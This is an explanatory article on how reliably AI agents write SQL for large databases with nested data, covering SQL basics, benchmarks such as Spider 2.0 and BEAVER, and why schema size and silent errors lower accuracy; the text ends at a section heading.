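# How reliably AI agents write SQL for large databases with nested data

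## What does an SQL agent do, and what makes a database hard to query?

Text-to-SQL is the task of turning a question in ordinary language into a query in SQL, the standard language of relational databases. Most people who need answers from a database cannot write SQL. Early systems filled in hand-written templates, and later ones used neural networks built for the task. Large language models now do most of this work, according to *Reimagining Text-to-SQL*, a survey of the field by Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026). Many newer systems are SQL agents, in which a program lets a language model explore the database, run queries and revise them before it answers.

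### Tables, joins and groups

A relational database keeps its data in tables. Each row describes one thing, such as a customer, and each column holds one property of it, such as a name. Take a small online shop. Its customers table has four rows:

| customer_id | name | country |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | Spain |
| 2 | Ben | Canada |
| 3 | Chloe | Canada |
| 4 | Dev | India |

Its orders table also has four:

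| order_id | customer_id | order_date | amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 1 | 2026-03-02 | 40 |
| 102 | 2 | 2026-03-05 | 25 |
| 103 | 2 | 2026-03-19 | 35 |
| 104 | 3 | 2026-04-01 | 50 |

In the customers table, customer_id is the primary key, a column whose value uniquely identifies each row. In the orders table, the same column is a foreign key, which links each order to the customer who placed it.

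Suppose the owner asks how much customers in each country spent in March 2026. The amounts are in one table and the countries in the other, so the query has to join them:

```sql
SELECT c.country, SUM(o.amount) AS total
FROM customers AS c
JOIN orders AS o ON o.customer_id = c.customer_id
WHERE o.order_date >= '2026-03-01'
  AND o.order_date < '2026-04-01'
GROUP BY c.country;
```

The JOIN line pairs every order with the customer who has the same customer_id. The WHERE lines keep the March orders and drop Chloe's, which came on April 1. GROUP BY then collects the remaining rows by country, and SUM adds up the amounts within each group. The result has two rows:

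| country | total |
|---|---|
| Canada | 60 |
| Spain | 40 |

India is missing from the result because Dev has no orders, and an ordinary join drops rows that have no match in the other table. *Joins Between Tables*, a tutorial for the widely used open-source database PostgreSQL, shows the same thing happening to the city of Hayward. A left outer join would keep such rows and leave the unmatched columns empty. It is unclear from the question whether the owner wants to see India with a total of zero.

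Longer questions need intermediate results. To find out how much the average customer spent in March, the query must first add up each customer's orders and then average the totals. SQL has a construct for this, the common table expression or CTE, which begins with the word WITH:

```sql
WITH per_customer AS (
  SELECT customer_id, SUM(amount) AS total
  FROM orders
  WHERE order_date >= '2026-03-01'
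    AND order_date < '2026-04-01'
  GROUP BY customer_id
)
SELECT AVG(total) FROM per_customer;
```

PostgreSQL's *WITH Queries (Common Table Expressions)* likens a CTE to a temporary table that exists for only one query. Here the CTE holds 40 for Ana and 60 for Ben, so the answer is 50. Two other queries would also run without error but return different answers. Averaging the March orders directly gives 33.33, the average per order. If the owner meant all four customers, including the two who bought nothing that month, the right answer is 25.

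### Data inside data

The shop also records visits to its website, in a third table. Each row is one session, meaning one visit by one person:

| session_id | customer_id | date | page_views |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9001 | 1 | 20260302 | [{page: home, products: []}, {page: footwear, products: [Boots, Sandals]}] |
| 9002 | 2 | 20260305 | [{page: footwear, products: [Boots, Sandals]}, {page: boots, products: [Boots]}] |
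| 9003 | 4 | 20260411 | [{page: home, products: [Sandals]}] |

The last column is nested. A single cell holds a list of page views, and each page view holds a list of products. A more traditional design would put page views and products in separate tables and join them when needed. Those joins take a lot of computing on large tables, so Google Cloud's *Specify nested and repeated columns in table schemas* recommends nesting for BigQuery, Google's data warehouse (a large database built for analysis). BigQuery allows up to 15 levels of nesting.

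The sessions table is a simplified version of a real one. For years Google Analytics, a service that tracks website traffic, delivered data to large customers in the format described in Google's *[UA] BigQuery Export schema [Legacy]*. Each row in that format is also a session and contains a list of "hits", such as page views, with products nested inside the hits. The date is text in the form YYYYMMDD. The session's start time is an integer in POSIX time, which counts seconds from 1970, while the time of each hit is the number of milliseconds after that start. Revenue is multiplied by a million and stored as an integer, so 2.40 appears as 2400000. Each day's data has its own table.

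### One shot or many steps

In the classic form of text-to-SQL the model gets one attempt. Dave and colleagues write it as

Q̂ = arg max<sub>Q</sub> Pr(Q | q, S)

where q is the question, S is the schema (the description of the tables and columns) and Q̂ is the query that the model rates most probable given both. Their example is a question about how many orders a shop received in 2023, over a table with a column named year, and the query follows almost word for word. The formula has no place for the data itself. In practice developers often add some sample values and documentation to the prompt, as Lei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Spider 2.0*, did when they tested one-shot methods on their benchmark of company-scale databases. Even so, the model commits to a query without seeing what it returns.

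An SQL agent works in a loop. In a common pattern called ReAct, the model reasons about what it needs, calls a tool, reads the result and reasons again. The agent in *Both Ends Count! Just How Good are LLM Agents at Text-to-"Big SQL"?* (Eizaguirre, Tissen and Sánchez-Artigas, 2026) follows this pattern and has four tools, which list the tables, fetch a schema, check a draft query and run it.

Such a loop might go as follows if the shop's owner asks how many sessions in March 2026 included a look at boots.

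1. The agent lists the tables and finds customers, orders and sessions.
2. It fetches the schema of sessions. The products are two levels down, inside page_views, and the date column contains text.
3. It overlooks the second point and drafts a query that compares the column with a proper date. The database refuses to compare text with a date and returns an error message.
4. The agent samples a few rows. Dates look like 20260302, and the product name is "Boots" with a capital letter.
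5. It rewrites the date filter to match, flattens the nested lists so that each product view becomes a row, and counts the rows with boots. The count is 3.
6. Since the shop has only two sessions in March, the agent looks at the rows behind the count. Session 9002 is there twice, because Ben saw boots on two pages. The agent counts distinct sessions instead and answers 2.

The final query, in BigQuery's version of SQL, is short:

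```sql
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT s.session_id)
FROM sessions AS s,
     UNNEST(s.page_views) AS v,
     UNNEST(v.products) AS p
WHERE s.date BETWEEN '20260301' AND '20260331'
  AND p = 'Boots';
```

The agent was lucky to get an error in step 3. If it had written the dates in its filter as plain text, from '2026-03-01' up to '2026-04-01', the database would have compared the strings character by character. Digits sort after hyphens, so no session would have matched, and the query would have returned 0 without an error. If the agent had skipped step 6, it would have answered 3.

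Real agents differ in how much of this they can do. Eizaguirre and colleagues stop their agent after one query because repeated runs over very large data cost money, so it could not have reached step 4 after the error. The SQL agent in *Simplicity is Enough* (2026) rewrites its query and retries after an execution error, and has a fifth tool that compares the answer with the original question. Lei and colleagues gave their agent up to 30 steps. On the tasks it solved, using models that are now two years old, it took 9.0 steps on average and never fewer than six.

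### Three sources of difficulty

Agents run into trouble on real databases for three main reasons, and the shop has two of them already.

- **Schema size.** A company database can have hundreds of tables and thousands of columns, many with similar names, and the agent must find the few that matter before it can write anything.
- **Nesting.** When a cell contains lists of records, the agent has to know what is inside, reach it with special syntax, and avoid counting the outer row once for every item in the list.
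- **Mixed data types.** The same kind of fact, such as a date or a price, can appear as text in one column, an integer in another and a proper date or decimal in a third, and a filter or sum that suits one of them fails or misleads on the others.

*FlexSQL* (Pham, He and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the first of these with its motivating example, a patent database. The task is to find materials science patents filed in early 2014 and count the earlier patents that each one cites. The database has 48 tables, but no table or column name contains "materials science". The subject appears only as nine codes, MS-01 to MS-09, in one column of a table named TECH_CLASS, and the database also has tables with names like CLASS_HIERARCHY and CLASS_SUBFIELD. The agent found the codes by listing the tables, reading the columns of the likely ones and retrieving the distinct values in those columns. Before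 writing the full query, it also ran a count on the filing dates, which were in another table.

Pham and colleagues tried two other systems on the question. Both did worse, though their queries produced no error messages. One missed TECH_CLASS and returned every patent from the quarter, whatever its field. The other found the right patents but merged three citation tables, and its counts were about ten times too high.

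### Errors that show and errors that don't

A query can fail in two ways. The database may reject it, for example because a column name is misspelled or a function belongs to another system's version of SQL. Or the query may run without an error message but return a wrong answer, which is a silent error. *TAHOE* (2026) likewise distinguishes syntax errors from semantic errors, and gives an example of each from Snowflake, another data warehouse. Snowflake rejects a column name that lacks its quotation marks, but it accepts a query that ends in LIMIT 1, which returns only one row even when several tie for first place and the user wanted them all.

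An agent can try to fix a rejected query because the error message usually points to the fault. A silent error produces no message, so a retry loop has nothing to react to. Pham and colleagues criticize systems that choose their tables once at the start and return to the database only to repair the finished query, because these repairs catch bad syntax but not a wrong table or a misread column.

Rao, Swarnakar and Syed (2026), in *An Iterative LangGraph Agent for Text-to-SQL*, measured both kinds of failure on a database of 8.6 million Chicago crime records. They compared a simple pipeline, which writes a query and runs it, with a fuller one that first has the database check the query and sends any error message back to the model, for up to three attempts in all. Across all runs, the fuller pipeline repaired all 160 queries that failed the first check, so every query it produced could run.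 With the most detailed prompt, however, about four of the 88 questions for which it produced a query still got a wrong result. A crude relevance filter had rejected another eight questions, which made the fuller pipeline worse overall. Given the same prompt and all 96 questions, the simple pipeline had about two queries fail visibly and about six return wrong results. Silent errors outnumbered visible ones even though the database had only four tables and no nested columns. These numbers are small and come from one model, and a language model helped with the scoring.

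A query that fails does less harm to the person asking than one that returns a wrong answer. Xu, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, point out that analysts often don't read the SQL behind an answer, and that for them a failed query is safe because they can see that it failed. They can then rephrase the question or ask a colleague. A wrong number looks like a right one and can go straight into a report. People who can't read SQL have no way to notice in the query that, for example, it averages over orders rather than customers. They have only the number, the agent's explanation and a rough sense of what is plausible, which catches some mistakes. Eizaguirre and colleagues treat a superfluous column as a minor fault because an experienced user can delete it, but they warn that a result with the wrong number of rows may pass unnoticed.

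The hardest cases are those where the number is correct under one reading of the question but not the one the user intended. Xu and colleagues give the example of two films that each cost $6 to rent, one for two days and the other for six. Averaging the two daily prices gives $2.00 per day, while dividing the average price by the average number of days gives $1.50. They asked four current models for the average rental price per day in a film-rental database. All four averaged the daily prices. Two mentioned that there was a choice of method, and only one of those also gave the other figure.

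## How often do agents answer correctly on company-scale databases?

Researchers use a benchmark to measure how often an agent is right. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions, each with a reference query, called the gold query, whose output is called the gold result. Execution accuracy is the share of questions for which the agent's query returns the gold result.

Spider 2.0 is a widely used benchmark for company-scale databases. On one version, the top score rose from about 24% in the first tests to 94% by February 2026, but the system that reached 94% worked from a set of business definitions for every database. Current models in a simple agent do worse. The best of ten that researchers tested in 2026 scored 70% on a variant of the same tasks.

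### The design of Spider 2.0

Older benchmarks use small databases. Spider 1.0, from 2018, has 27 columns per database on average, and methods built on GPT-4 eventually answered 91.2% of its questions correctly. On BIRD, a harder benchmark from 2023, these methods answered 73.0% correctly. Lei and colleagues wanted databases closer to those that companies use, so they collected 213, mostly from BigQuery's public data, Snowflake's data marketplace and similar sources. They accepted only databases with more than 200 columns or a nested schema.

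| | Spider 1.0 | BIRD | Spider 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test questions | 2,147 | 1,789 | 632 |
| Columns per database | 27.1 | 54.2 | 743.5 |
| Tokens per gold query | 18.5 | 30.9 | 148.3 |

A token here is any piece of text between two spaces. The query that counted the shop's sessions with boots has 23 tokens, and a typical gold query in Spider 2.0 is about six times as long.

Lei and colleagues gathered 1,021 complex queries from tutorials and forums and kept 547, all with more than 50 tokens. A model might have seen the originals in training, so eight annotators rewrote them. Most rewrites changed details such as a filter or the format of the answer. One, for example, added the condition that a trip be faster by Citi Bike than by taxi. In 42% of cases, the annotators changed what the query was for. They then wrote a question to fit each query, and at least three people reviewed the result.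 The first reviewers found errors in 45% of the examples. After corrections, a second round found errors in 5%, which the team also fixed.

The benchmark now has three settings:

- Spider 2.0-Snow has 547 questions, all on Snowflake.
- Spider 2.0-Lite has 547 questions from the same source material, with 214 on BigQuery, 198 on Snowflake and 135 on SQLite, a small database system that runs on a single computer. Each system has its own dialect, or version of SQL.
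- Spider 2.0-DBT has 68 tasks in which the agent works on a whole project of files.

The original setting combined the questions in Lite with 78 project tasks and a few others, 632 in all. Lei and colleagues replaced it with the DBT setting in May 2025.

### The first results

The first scores were very low. Using OpenAI's GPT-4o, the one-shot prompting method DAIL-SQL scored 86.6% on Spider 1.0, but only 5.7% on Spider 2.0-Lite and 2.2% on Spider 2.0-Snow.

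Letting the model explore the database improved results. Spider-Agent, a simple agent built by Lei and colleagues, reached 13.2% on Lite with GPT-4o, more than twice the DAIL-SQL score. The best result across all 632 tasks was 21.4%, from Spider-Agent with o1-preview, an early model that reasons at length before it answers. Long queries were the hardest: on Snow, o1-preview succeeded on 39.8% of questions whose gold query had fewer than 80 tokens and 15.6% of those with 160 or more.

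### What the early agents got wrong

Lei and colleagues examined 300 randomly chosen examples to see what went wrong. Of the errors, 27.6% were in schema linking, which means finding the tables and columns a question refers to. Agents picked a wrong column more often than a wrong table. Another 8.3% were join errors. Many BigQuery databases don't declare their foreign keys, so a model has to guess from names and descriptions which columns match.

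Mistakes in the analysis itself were the largest category of errors, at 35.5%. About half of these, or 17.7% of all errors, were in query planning, which means breaking a question into intermediate results and combining them in the right order. One question was which weekly group of new app users had the highest retention rate in its fourth week. The query has to assign each user to a week, count the users in each group, count those who came back in the fourth week, and divide the second count by the first. The model left out the division and chose the group with the most returning users, which could be a larger group with a lower retention rate.

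Another 10.3% of errors involved functions specific to a SQL dialect, such as those for dates or geographic distances. The last 7.5% were calculation errors. Lei and colleagues give the example of a user who wants the number of taxi trips and the average fare for each of ten quantiles of duration, counting only trips that last 1 to 50 minutes after rounding. The gold query divides the 50 possible durations into ten five-minute groups. The model instead sorted the trips into ten groups with equal numbers of trips, which is the more usual meaning of quantiles. It also skipped the rounding, so it left out trips of 30 to 59 seconds, which round up to one minute. Omitting those trips was clearly a mistake, but the different grouping looks more like the result of an ambiguous question.

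Agents solved 11.5% of the tasks that came with a document defining a term or formula, compared with 26.6% of the rest. They usually explored the database well and had a sensible plan, but they failed to turn the document's requirements into SQL.

Agents also did poorly on tasks that involved completing a project in dbt, a tool many companies use to build tables out of other tables through linked SQL files. The agent has to read the unfinished project, write the missing parts and produce the right tables in the database. One mistake in an early file can spoil everything that depends on it. The best agent solved 10 of 78 such tasks (12.82%). In one failure, it had to sort a company's monthly recurring revenue into categories but never looked up the rules, which were in one of the project's text files.

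### From 24% to 94%

Scores on Snow rose quickly after that. ReFoRCE, an agent Hao AI Lab developed with Snowflake, took first place in early 2025 with 31.26%. By August 2025 an Alibaba Cloud agent led with 59.78%, according to BestHub's *How DB‑Surfer's Agentic NL2SQL Beats the Spider 2.0 Benchmark*. *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?* (Khoeurn, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that QUVI, an agent running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, had reached 94.15% by February 2026. QUVI also ranked first on Lite and DBT.

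A copy of the leaderboard from May 31, 2026 has a lower top score of 90.31%, from a system called Native mini. That copy doesn't list QUVI, so the table was probably some months out of date. Five systems on it score above 80%, including entries from AT&T and ByteDance.

Progress on Lite is harder to follow. ReFoRCE led with 30.35%, and Oracle later announced that it had taken first place with 72.02%. Lite may be more difficult for some systems because they have to handle three SQL dialects.

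The 94% score is not the chance of a correct answer in a company, for three reasons. First, QUVI has a semantic layer, a set of definitions that connects business terms to tables and columns, for every database in the test. A company that wants similar results has to write and maintain such definitions for its own data. Second, the benchmark has no separate training questions, and Lei and colleagues have published gold results so that developers can score themselves. Developers can therefore adjust a system to the same questions that determine its rank. Third, the gold results are often unreliable. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026) found an annotation error rate of 62.8% in Spider 2.0-Snow.

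### Better models or better scaffolds?

An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the program that gives the model tools, instructions and rules for retrying. Readers can use the leaderboard to compare different models on the same scaffold, or different scaffolds with the same model. With Spider-Agent as the scaffold, GPT-4o scores 12.98% on Snow and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder scores 31.08%, the highest Spider-Agent result in the table. A few weaker models score below GPT-4o.

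Changing the scaffold made a larger difference for most of the models that appear with both kinds:

| Model | Spider-Agent | A specialised scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 23.58% | 31.26% (ReFoRCE) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8.78% | 38.03% (ReFoRCE) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.78% | 61.43% (WindAgent) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10.55% | 63.80% (DSR-SQL) |

Some of this gap may come from changes in scoring, since Lei and colleagues have corrected their evaluation scripts and gold results over time. However, GPT-4o's 12.98% is unchanged from their original paper, and scoring changes alone seem unlikely to explain a rise from 10.55% to 63.80%.

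All of these models are now old, and newer ones have produced different results. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Spider 2.0-AIFunc*, rewrote 465 of the Snow tasks so that the query has to call Snowflake's built-in AI functions, which can, for example, classify a customer review as a complaint about shipping. They ran ten models from late 2025 and early 2026 in Spider-Agent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest at 70.3%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 69.0%, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 67.1% and GPT-5.4 at 63.0%. The best open-weight model, Kimi K2.5, scored 58.1%.

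These numbers don't carry over directly to the original Snow tasks. The AI functions add new ways to fail, but Liu and colleagues also reworded the questions to be less ambiguous and gave the models a guide to the functions. Still, a scaffold that scored at most 31% on Snow now scores about 70% on closely related tasks, and much of that improvement must come from the models.

The specialised scaffolds no longer helped in this test. With Sonnet 4.6, AutoLink scored 68.6% and ReFoRCE 68.5%, practically the same as Spider-Agent, while DSR-SQL scored lower, at 62.2%. Liu and colleagues suggest that a separate procedure for choosing tables may be less useful with strong models, or that such procedures don't suit queries with AI functions. Their results are consistent with either explanation.

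Khoeurn and colleagues provide evidence that the scaffold still matters on ordinary questions. They ran QUVI three times on each of Lite's SQLite and BigQuery tasks. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, it averaged 80.0% on SQLite and 64.8% on BigQuery. When they replaced one of its tools, which translated business terms into SQL, with a simple lookup of the table and column behind each term, the BigQuery score rose to 83.1%. So even a strong model can gain 18 points when it gets the same facts about a database in a more convenient form.

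The model matters at least as much. Unmodified QUVI averaged 15.6% on the SQLite tasks with the small open-weight model Qwen3.5-9B and 59.5% with the larger Qwen3.5-27B. Both scores are low for a system that led the leaderboard, although Khoeurn and colleagues turned off the models' extended reasoning, which may have lowered them. About a fifth of the tasks switched between right and wrong across two runs of the same agent, so a lead of a few points in a single run is weak evidence of a real difference.

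### Errors of the newer models

Newer models rarely write SQL that the database rejects. In the test by Liu and colleagues, 99.4% of Opus 4.6's queries ran without an error or timeout, but only 70.3% returned the gold result. If the gold results are right, nearly all of its failures were silent errors.

Agents still have difficulty with schema linking. Liu and colleagues examined 30 tasks that Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 all failed. In 57% of them, a model used a wrong table, column or similar element, and in 47% it omitted a filter or used a wrong one. Many tasks had both problems. In seven of the 30, the gold query was doubtful, for example because it included a condition that wasn't in the question.

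In a second sample of 30, from tasks that at least one of the three strong models solved, the most common problem was the logic of the query (40%). Models applied a filter after a step instead of before it, or added values up at the wrong level. Lei and colleagues described much the same planning mistakes, but the two studies use different categories, so their percentages aren't comparable.

### Late-2026 models and products

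Anthropic and OpenAI do not appear to have published Spider 2.0 scores for their newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Interfaze's *Spider-2.0-Lite* lists a score of 50.6% for the slightly older Claude Sonnet 5, but Interfaze sells a competing model, which ranks first in its table.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues wrote in *Putting Task Expertise into RL* (August 2026) that frontier models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra can score in the mid-80s on BIRD, while humans score 92.96%. In November, Sarı reported in *AIM-Text-to-SQL Benchmark* that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 87.8% and Fable 5.2 scored 86.4% on a selection of BIRD questions. Each model first had to pick the right database out of 11, and its score excludes the questions where it picked a wrong one. The two scores therefore cover somewhat different sets of questions, and the models also ran in different software.

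Spider 2.0's databases have about 14 times as many columns as BIRD's. In the first tests, DAIL-SQL with GPT-4o scored 57.4% on BIRD and 5.7% on Spider 2.0-Lite, so a good BIRD score was then a very poor guide to performance on large databases. The gap is probably much smaller for current models, but nobody seems to have measured it for Fable 5.2 or Opus 5.5.

Companies are buying such agents anyway, sometimes without a published accuracy figure. On September 10, 2026, OpenAI launched a data agent inside ChatGPT Work, its product for office tasks. The agent connects to BigQuery, Snowflake, Databricks and other systems, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work for Data Teams* says users need no specialized skills.

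Kerner (2026) reports in *OpenAI's new data agent skips a benchmark* that OpenAI's data agent grew out of an internal tool that serves more than 3,500 people at the company and covers 70,000 datasets. OpenAI published no accuracy figure with the launch. Arpan Shah, who runs the business unit responsible for the agent, told Kerner that the company compares the agent's results with those of its own data tools, but gave no number. Shah also said that everyone at OpenAI can now get answers to their data questions without help, while only a very small fraction could a year earlier. His claim is about how many people can use the tool and doesn't show how often its answers are correct.

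## Why do errors rise with the number of tables and columns?

A larger database gives an agent more wrong tables and columns to choose from. Most queries need several right ones, so even a small chance of missing each one adds up to a larger chance of a wrong query. Large databases also tend to come with harder questions, cryptic names and missing documentation. Tests that separate these factors suggest that the difficulty of the question often affects errors more than the number of tables does.

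### Schema linking step by step

With the shop's three tables, schema linking takes almost no effort. *BEAVER* (Chen, Wenz and colleagues, 2024) gives a harder example from a university's data warehouse. Part of the question asks for the rooms in the Stata building with an area greater than 400, and for the courses that meet there. An agent has to do roughly the following.

1. Pick out the phrases that must correspond to something in the database, such as "rooms" and "Stata building".
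2. Find the tables. The full question needs five, including one named FCLT_ROOMS.
3. Find the columns. FCLT_ROOMS identifies each building by a number, in the column FCLT_BUILDING_KEY.
4. Find the values. FCLT_ROOMS has no building names, so the agent has to look in another table, BUILDINGS, recognise the Ray and Maria Stata Center, and note that its key is 32.
5. Find the columns that join the tables. A room's identifier is in FCLT_ROOM_KEY in one table and in MEET_PLACE in another.

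The gold query is more than 100 lines long and doesn't use the BUILDINGS table. An agent that looks only for tables to include in its query would therefore skip BUILDINGS, the table that contains the number 32.

### Where the search goes wrong

The simplest way to give a model the schema is to put all of it in the prompt. This works for the shop but not for the largest databases in Spider 2.0, which have 60,000 to 72,000 columns according to Pham and colleagues. BIRD Team's *LiveSQLBench* (2025), another benchmark, has a version with large databases of about 1,000 columns each. Prompts in that version average about 84,000 tokens, the units of text that models read, which are often pieces of words. This is about 84 tokens per column, although the prompts also contain documentation. At the same rate, a schema of 60,000 columns would take about five million tokens, more than most models can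 read at once.

Column counts can overstate the problem. In the Google Analytics format described earlier, each day's data has its own table, so a year of data repeats the same columns 365 times. Pham and colleagues group such tables before their agent starts and remove empty columns, but the remaining schema can still be too large for a prompt.

Extra tables and columns can make a model less reliable even when the schema fits in the prompt. In Huxiu's *从AI取数到智能分析* (2026) ("From AI data retrieval to intelligent analysis"), an engineer describes building a data agent at an unnamed company. A search for relevant tables might return a dozen or more, each with over a hundred columns, when only one to three of the tables are useful. The engineer says the rest waste space and make the model worse at using what it has read.

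In the same account, errors also arose because many tables looked alike. The first version of the system, in 2024, indexed all the tables that someone had accessed in the previous 30 days, about a million in total. It retrieved the tables whose descriptions were most similar to the question, and a model then wrote the SQL in one step. Fewer than 40% of its queries returned the right result. The warehouse was organised in layers, and many of its tables had nearly the same structure and differed only in small details. The similarity search could not reliably tell them apart and often returned tables that looked relevant but were wrong.

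The team measured a mean reciprocal rank of about 56% for the search. Each question scores 1 if the right table comes first in the list, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on, and the mean reciprocal rank is the average of these scores. An average of 56% could mean that the right table was usually second, or that it was first about half the time and far down the list otherwise.

The million tables don't explain all of the failures. Only 50 to 60% of the generated queries had valid syntax, so the database would have rejected many of them regardless of which tables the search found. The model mixed in functions from other SQL dialects and invented columns. The test set was also simplified and had just over 50 questions. Still, this is one of the few accounts with numbers from a company's own warehouse, and the first problem it lists is the system's failure to find the right table.

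Similar names cause trouble in much smaller databases too. Dave and colleagues give the example of a question that mentions a "name" when the database has separate columns for actors' and directors' names. *ESQ-Bench* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) includes a synthetic banking database that imitates the effects of decades of system changes, with customers appearing in tables called CUSTOMER, PARTY, CLIENT and COUNTERPARTY. Occasionally the choice of table doesn't matter. *BenchPress* (2025) notes that several queries can often answer the same question in MIT's data warehouse, partly because it contains materialized views, which are stored query results. A test that accepts only the tables in the gold query would count some of these correct choices as linking errors.

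After finding the right tables, the agent has to connect them. In the shop, both tables have a customer_id column, and a declared foreign key would confirm the link. Without one, as in many of Spider 2.0's BigQuery databases, the agent has to guess. Column names don't always help. Nothing in the names FCLT_ROOM_KEY and MEET_PLACE suggests that the two columns match. More tables also mean more ways to connect them. In the databases that Chen and colleagues collected, a table can be joined to 9.8 others on average, so there are roughly 940 possible routes of three joins from one table, including routes that double back. Many queries that follow these routes would run without an error but return a wrong answer.

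Sometimes no name in the schema matches the question, as with "materials science" in the patent database. The agent had to read the values to find the subject codes, so a larger or better-organised prompt would not have helped if it listed only tables and columns.

### How small error rates add up

Suppose that a query needs *k* tables and columns, and that the agent finds each one independently with probability *p*. The probability that it finds all of them is

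P(all found) = p<sup>k</sup>

With ten items and a 95% chance for each, the agent finds all ten only 60% of the time.

| Chance of finding each item | 3 items needed | 10 items needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 35% |
| 95% | 86% | 60% |
| 99% | 97% | 90% |

A query can realistically need about ten tables and columns. In *SQL Schema Retrieval*, Zeng, Yu and colleagues extracted the tables and columns from the gold queries of several benchmarks. In the large version of LiveSQLBench, the average query needs 2.7 tables and 6.5 columns, or about nine in total.

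The question determines *k*, while the size of the database affects *p*. Suppose a question needs ten items, each with look-alikes elsewhere in the schema, and the agent has a 1% chance of being misled by each look-alike. It gets all ten items right 90% of the time with one look-alike per item, 60% with five, and 13% with twenty. In this model, only plausible alternatives cause errors, so a thousand extra payroll tables would hardly affect accuracy on a question about patents, but ten more tables of patent classifications might reduce it.

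Real agents' errors aren't independent, because an agent usually sees all of a table's columns when it finds the table and misses them all when it doesn't. Errors therefore cluster in fewer questions, and the chance of finding everything is higher than the formula gives. An agent that can return to the schema may also notice that something is missing. The formula is most useful for showing that a system that finds 95% of the items it needs on average may still miss at least one on a large share of its questions.

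### Missing tables and extra tables

Researchers measure the quality of schema linking by recall and precision. Recall is the share of needed tables that the system finds. Precision is the share of selected tables that the query needs. A system can reach perfect recall by selecting every table, but its precision will then be very low.

Pham and colleagues compared several systems on Spider 2.0-Snow, including their own agent, FlexSQL:

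| System and model | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| ReFoRCE, several OpenAI models | 99.73% | 66.83% |
| DSR-SQL, DeepSeek-V3 | 91.13% | 75.62% |
| FlexSQL (first plan), gpt-oss-120b | 89.13% | 87.26% |
| CHESS, gpt-oss-120b | 73.36% | 69.21% |
| ReFoRCE, DeepSeek-V3 | 62.59% | 58.09% |

For a question that needs three tables, ReFoRCE at its best rates would select about 4.5 tables on average, including practically all of the three it needs and 1.5 it doesn't. FlexSQL would select about 3.1, including 0.4 unnecessary ones, but would miss a needed table on up to a third of such questions.

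Leaving out a table the query needs is usually worse than including an extra one. A system that selects its tables only once can't answer correctly if it missed one it needs, whereas a good model can ignore an extra table. This is a reason to favour recall, as ReFoRCE does by keeping all the candidate tables and filtering them only when they don't fit in the prompt.

Extra tables also cause problems, because they take up space and give the model more opportunities to use the wrong data. On the patent question, one system missed the table of subject codes, and another merged too many citation tables. The second system produced several candidate queries to choose from by vote, but all contained the same mistake, so a vote could not have corrected it.

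The comparison has some weaknesses. The two ReFoRCE rows come from other researchers' releases, and the 37-point difference in recall between them shows how much the result depends on the model or the method of measurement. Pham and colleagues also report that FlexSQL reaches about 95% on both measures when they take the best of eight plans for each question, but an agent in use has no answer key for identifying the best plan. Agents can also fail after finding the right tables. FlexSQL missed a table on perhaps a third of questions at most, but with the same model 45% of its single attempts returned a wrong result.

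*EviLink* (2026), another study of schema linking on Spider 2.0-Snow, evaluates methods on completeness, relevance and token use. Token use matters because a system can often improve completeness and relevance by reading more of the database, which costs more. In LiveSQLBench tests on databases with only about ten tables each, an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, cost about $0.06 per task when it wrote the SQL directly. It cost about $0.89 per task as an agent that received all the schema and documentation and could run queries.

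### BEAVER and the private warehouse

Most benchmarks use public databases, which a model may have seen in training. Chen and colleagues built BEAVER from private ones. They first published it in 2024 and have since expanded it. Its 812 tables come from three warehouses:

- A university's Oracle warehouse covers courses, staff, libraries and buildings, and has 97 tables.
- A research laboratory uses five MySQL databases to manage its computing cluster, with 366 tables.
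- A residential facility uses two MySQL databases for check-ins, packages and events, with 349 tables.

The organisations could share only one month of query logs and reports. From these, six graduate students and six database administrators produced 254 questions with gold queries. The team then removed the table names and values from real queries, which left 594 templates. GPT-5.2 drafted new queries by filling in and combining the templates, and experts checked them. The final benchmark has 9,128 questions, about 97% of them synthetic. Averaged over seven models, ReFoRCE scored 8.2% on the real questions and 9.5% on the synthetic ones, so the synthetic questions are probably not much harder.

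These scores are far below those on Spider 2.0. ReFoRCE achieved the best result in the paper, 11.4%, with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and scored 10.8% with GPT-5.2. To find out where the systems fail, Chen and colleagues gave them parts of the answer. In one test, they received the exact tables, join keys and columns from the gold query. In another, they also received the meaning of specialised terms, such as the building key for Stata, and a breakdown of the question into smaller ones. The table below gives ReFoRCE's averages over the seven models. F1 combines precision and recall into one number.

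| Help given | Correct answers | Tables (F1) | Join keys (F1) | Columns (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 70.1 | 35.5 | 61.6 |
| Tables, join keys and columns | 18.9% | 91.3 | 71.9 | 82.1 |
| All of the above, terms and sub-questions | 25.9% | 91.9 | 75.7 | 83.4 |

Without help, the systems were much worse at joining tables than at finding them. Giving them the right tables, join keys and columns doubled their accuracy on the same questions, which is good evidence that poor schema linking causes many errors. More than 80% of the answers were still wrong, although GPT-5.2 reached 30.1% accuracy with all the help.

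The models didn't use all the help they received. Even with the correct join keys in the prompt, their queries scored only 71.9 on that measure. When Chen and colleagues examined 275 wrong queries from systems that had received help, 35.2% of the errors were in schema linking and 46.8% were in the analysis, such as grouping rows at the wrong level or choosing the wrong function. The gain from 9.5% to 18.9% therefore shows how much a better search could help these systems, and a model that followed the hints more closely might gain more.

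The scores also depend on how the systems got the schema. The databases were too large to fit in the prompts, so a separate search program gave the systems only the tables most similar to each question. An agent that could browse the whole database might find tables that this program missed. The tested models are also about a year old. In May 2026, the project's page described a private test set of 1,150 questions but listed no scores for newer models, so it is unclear how much of the gap remains.

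### Is it the size or the questions?

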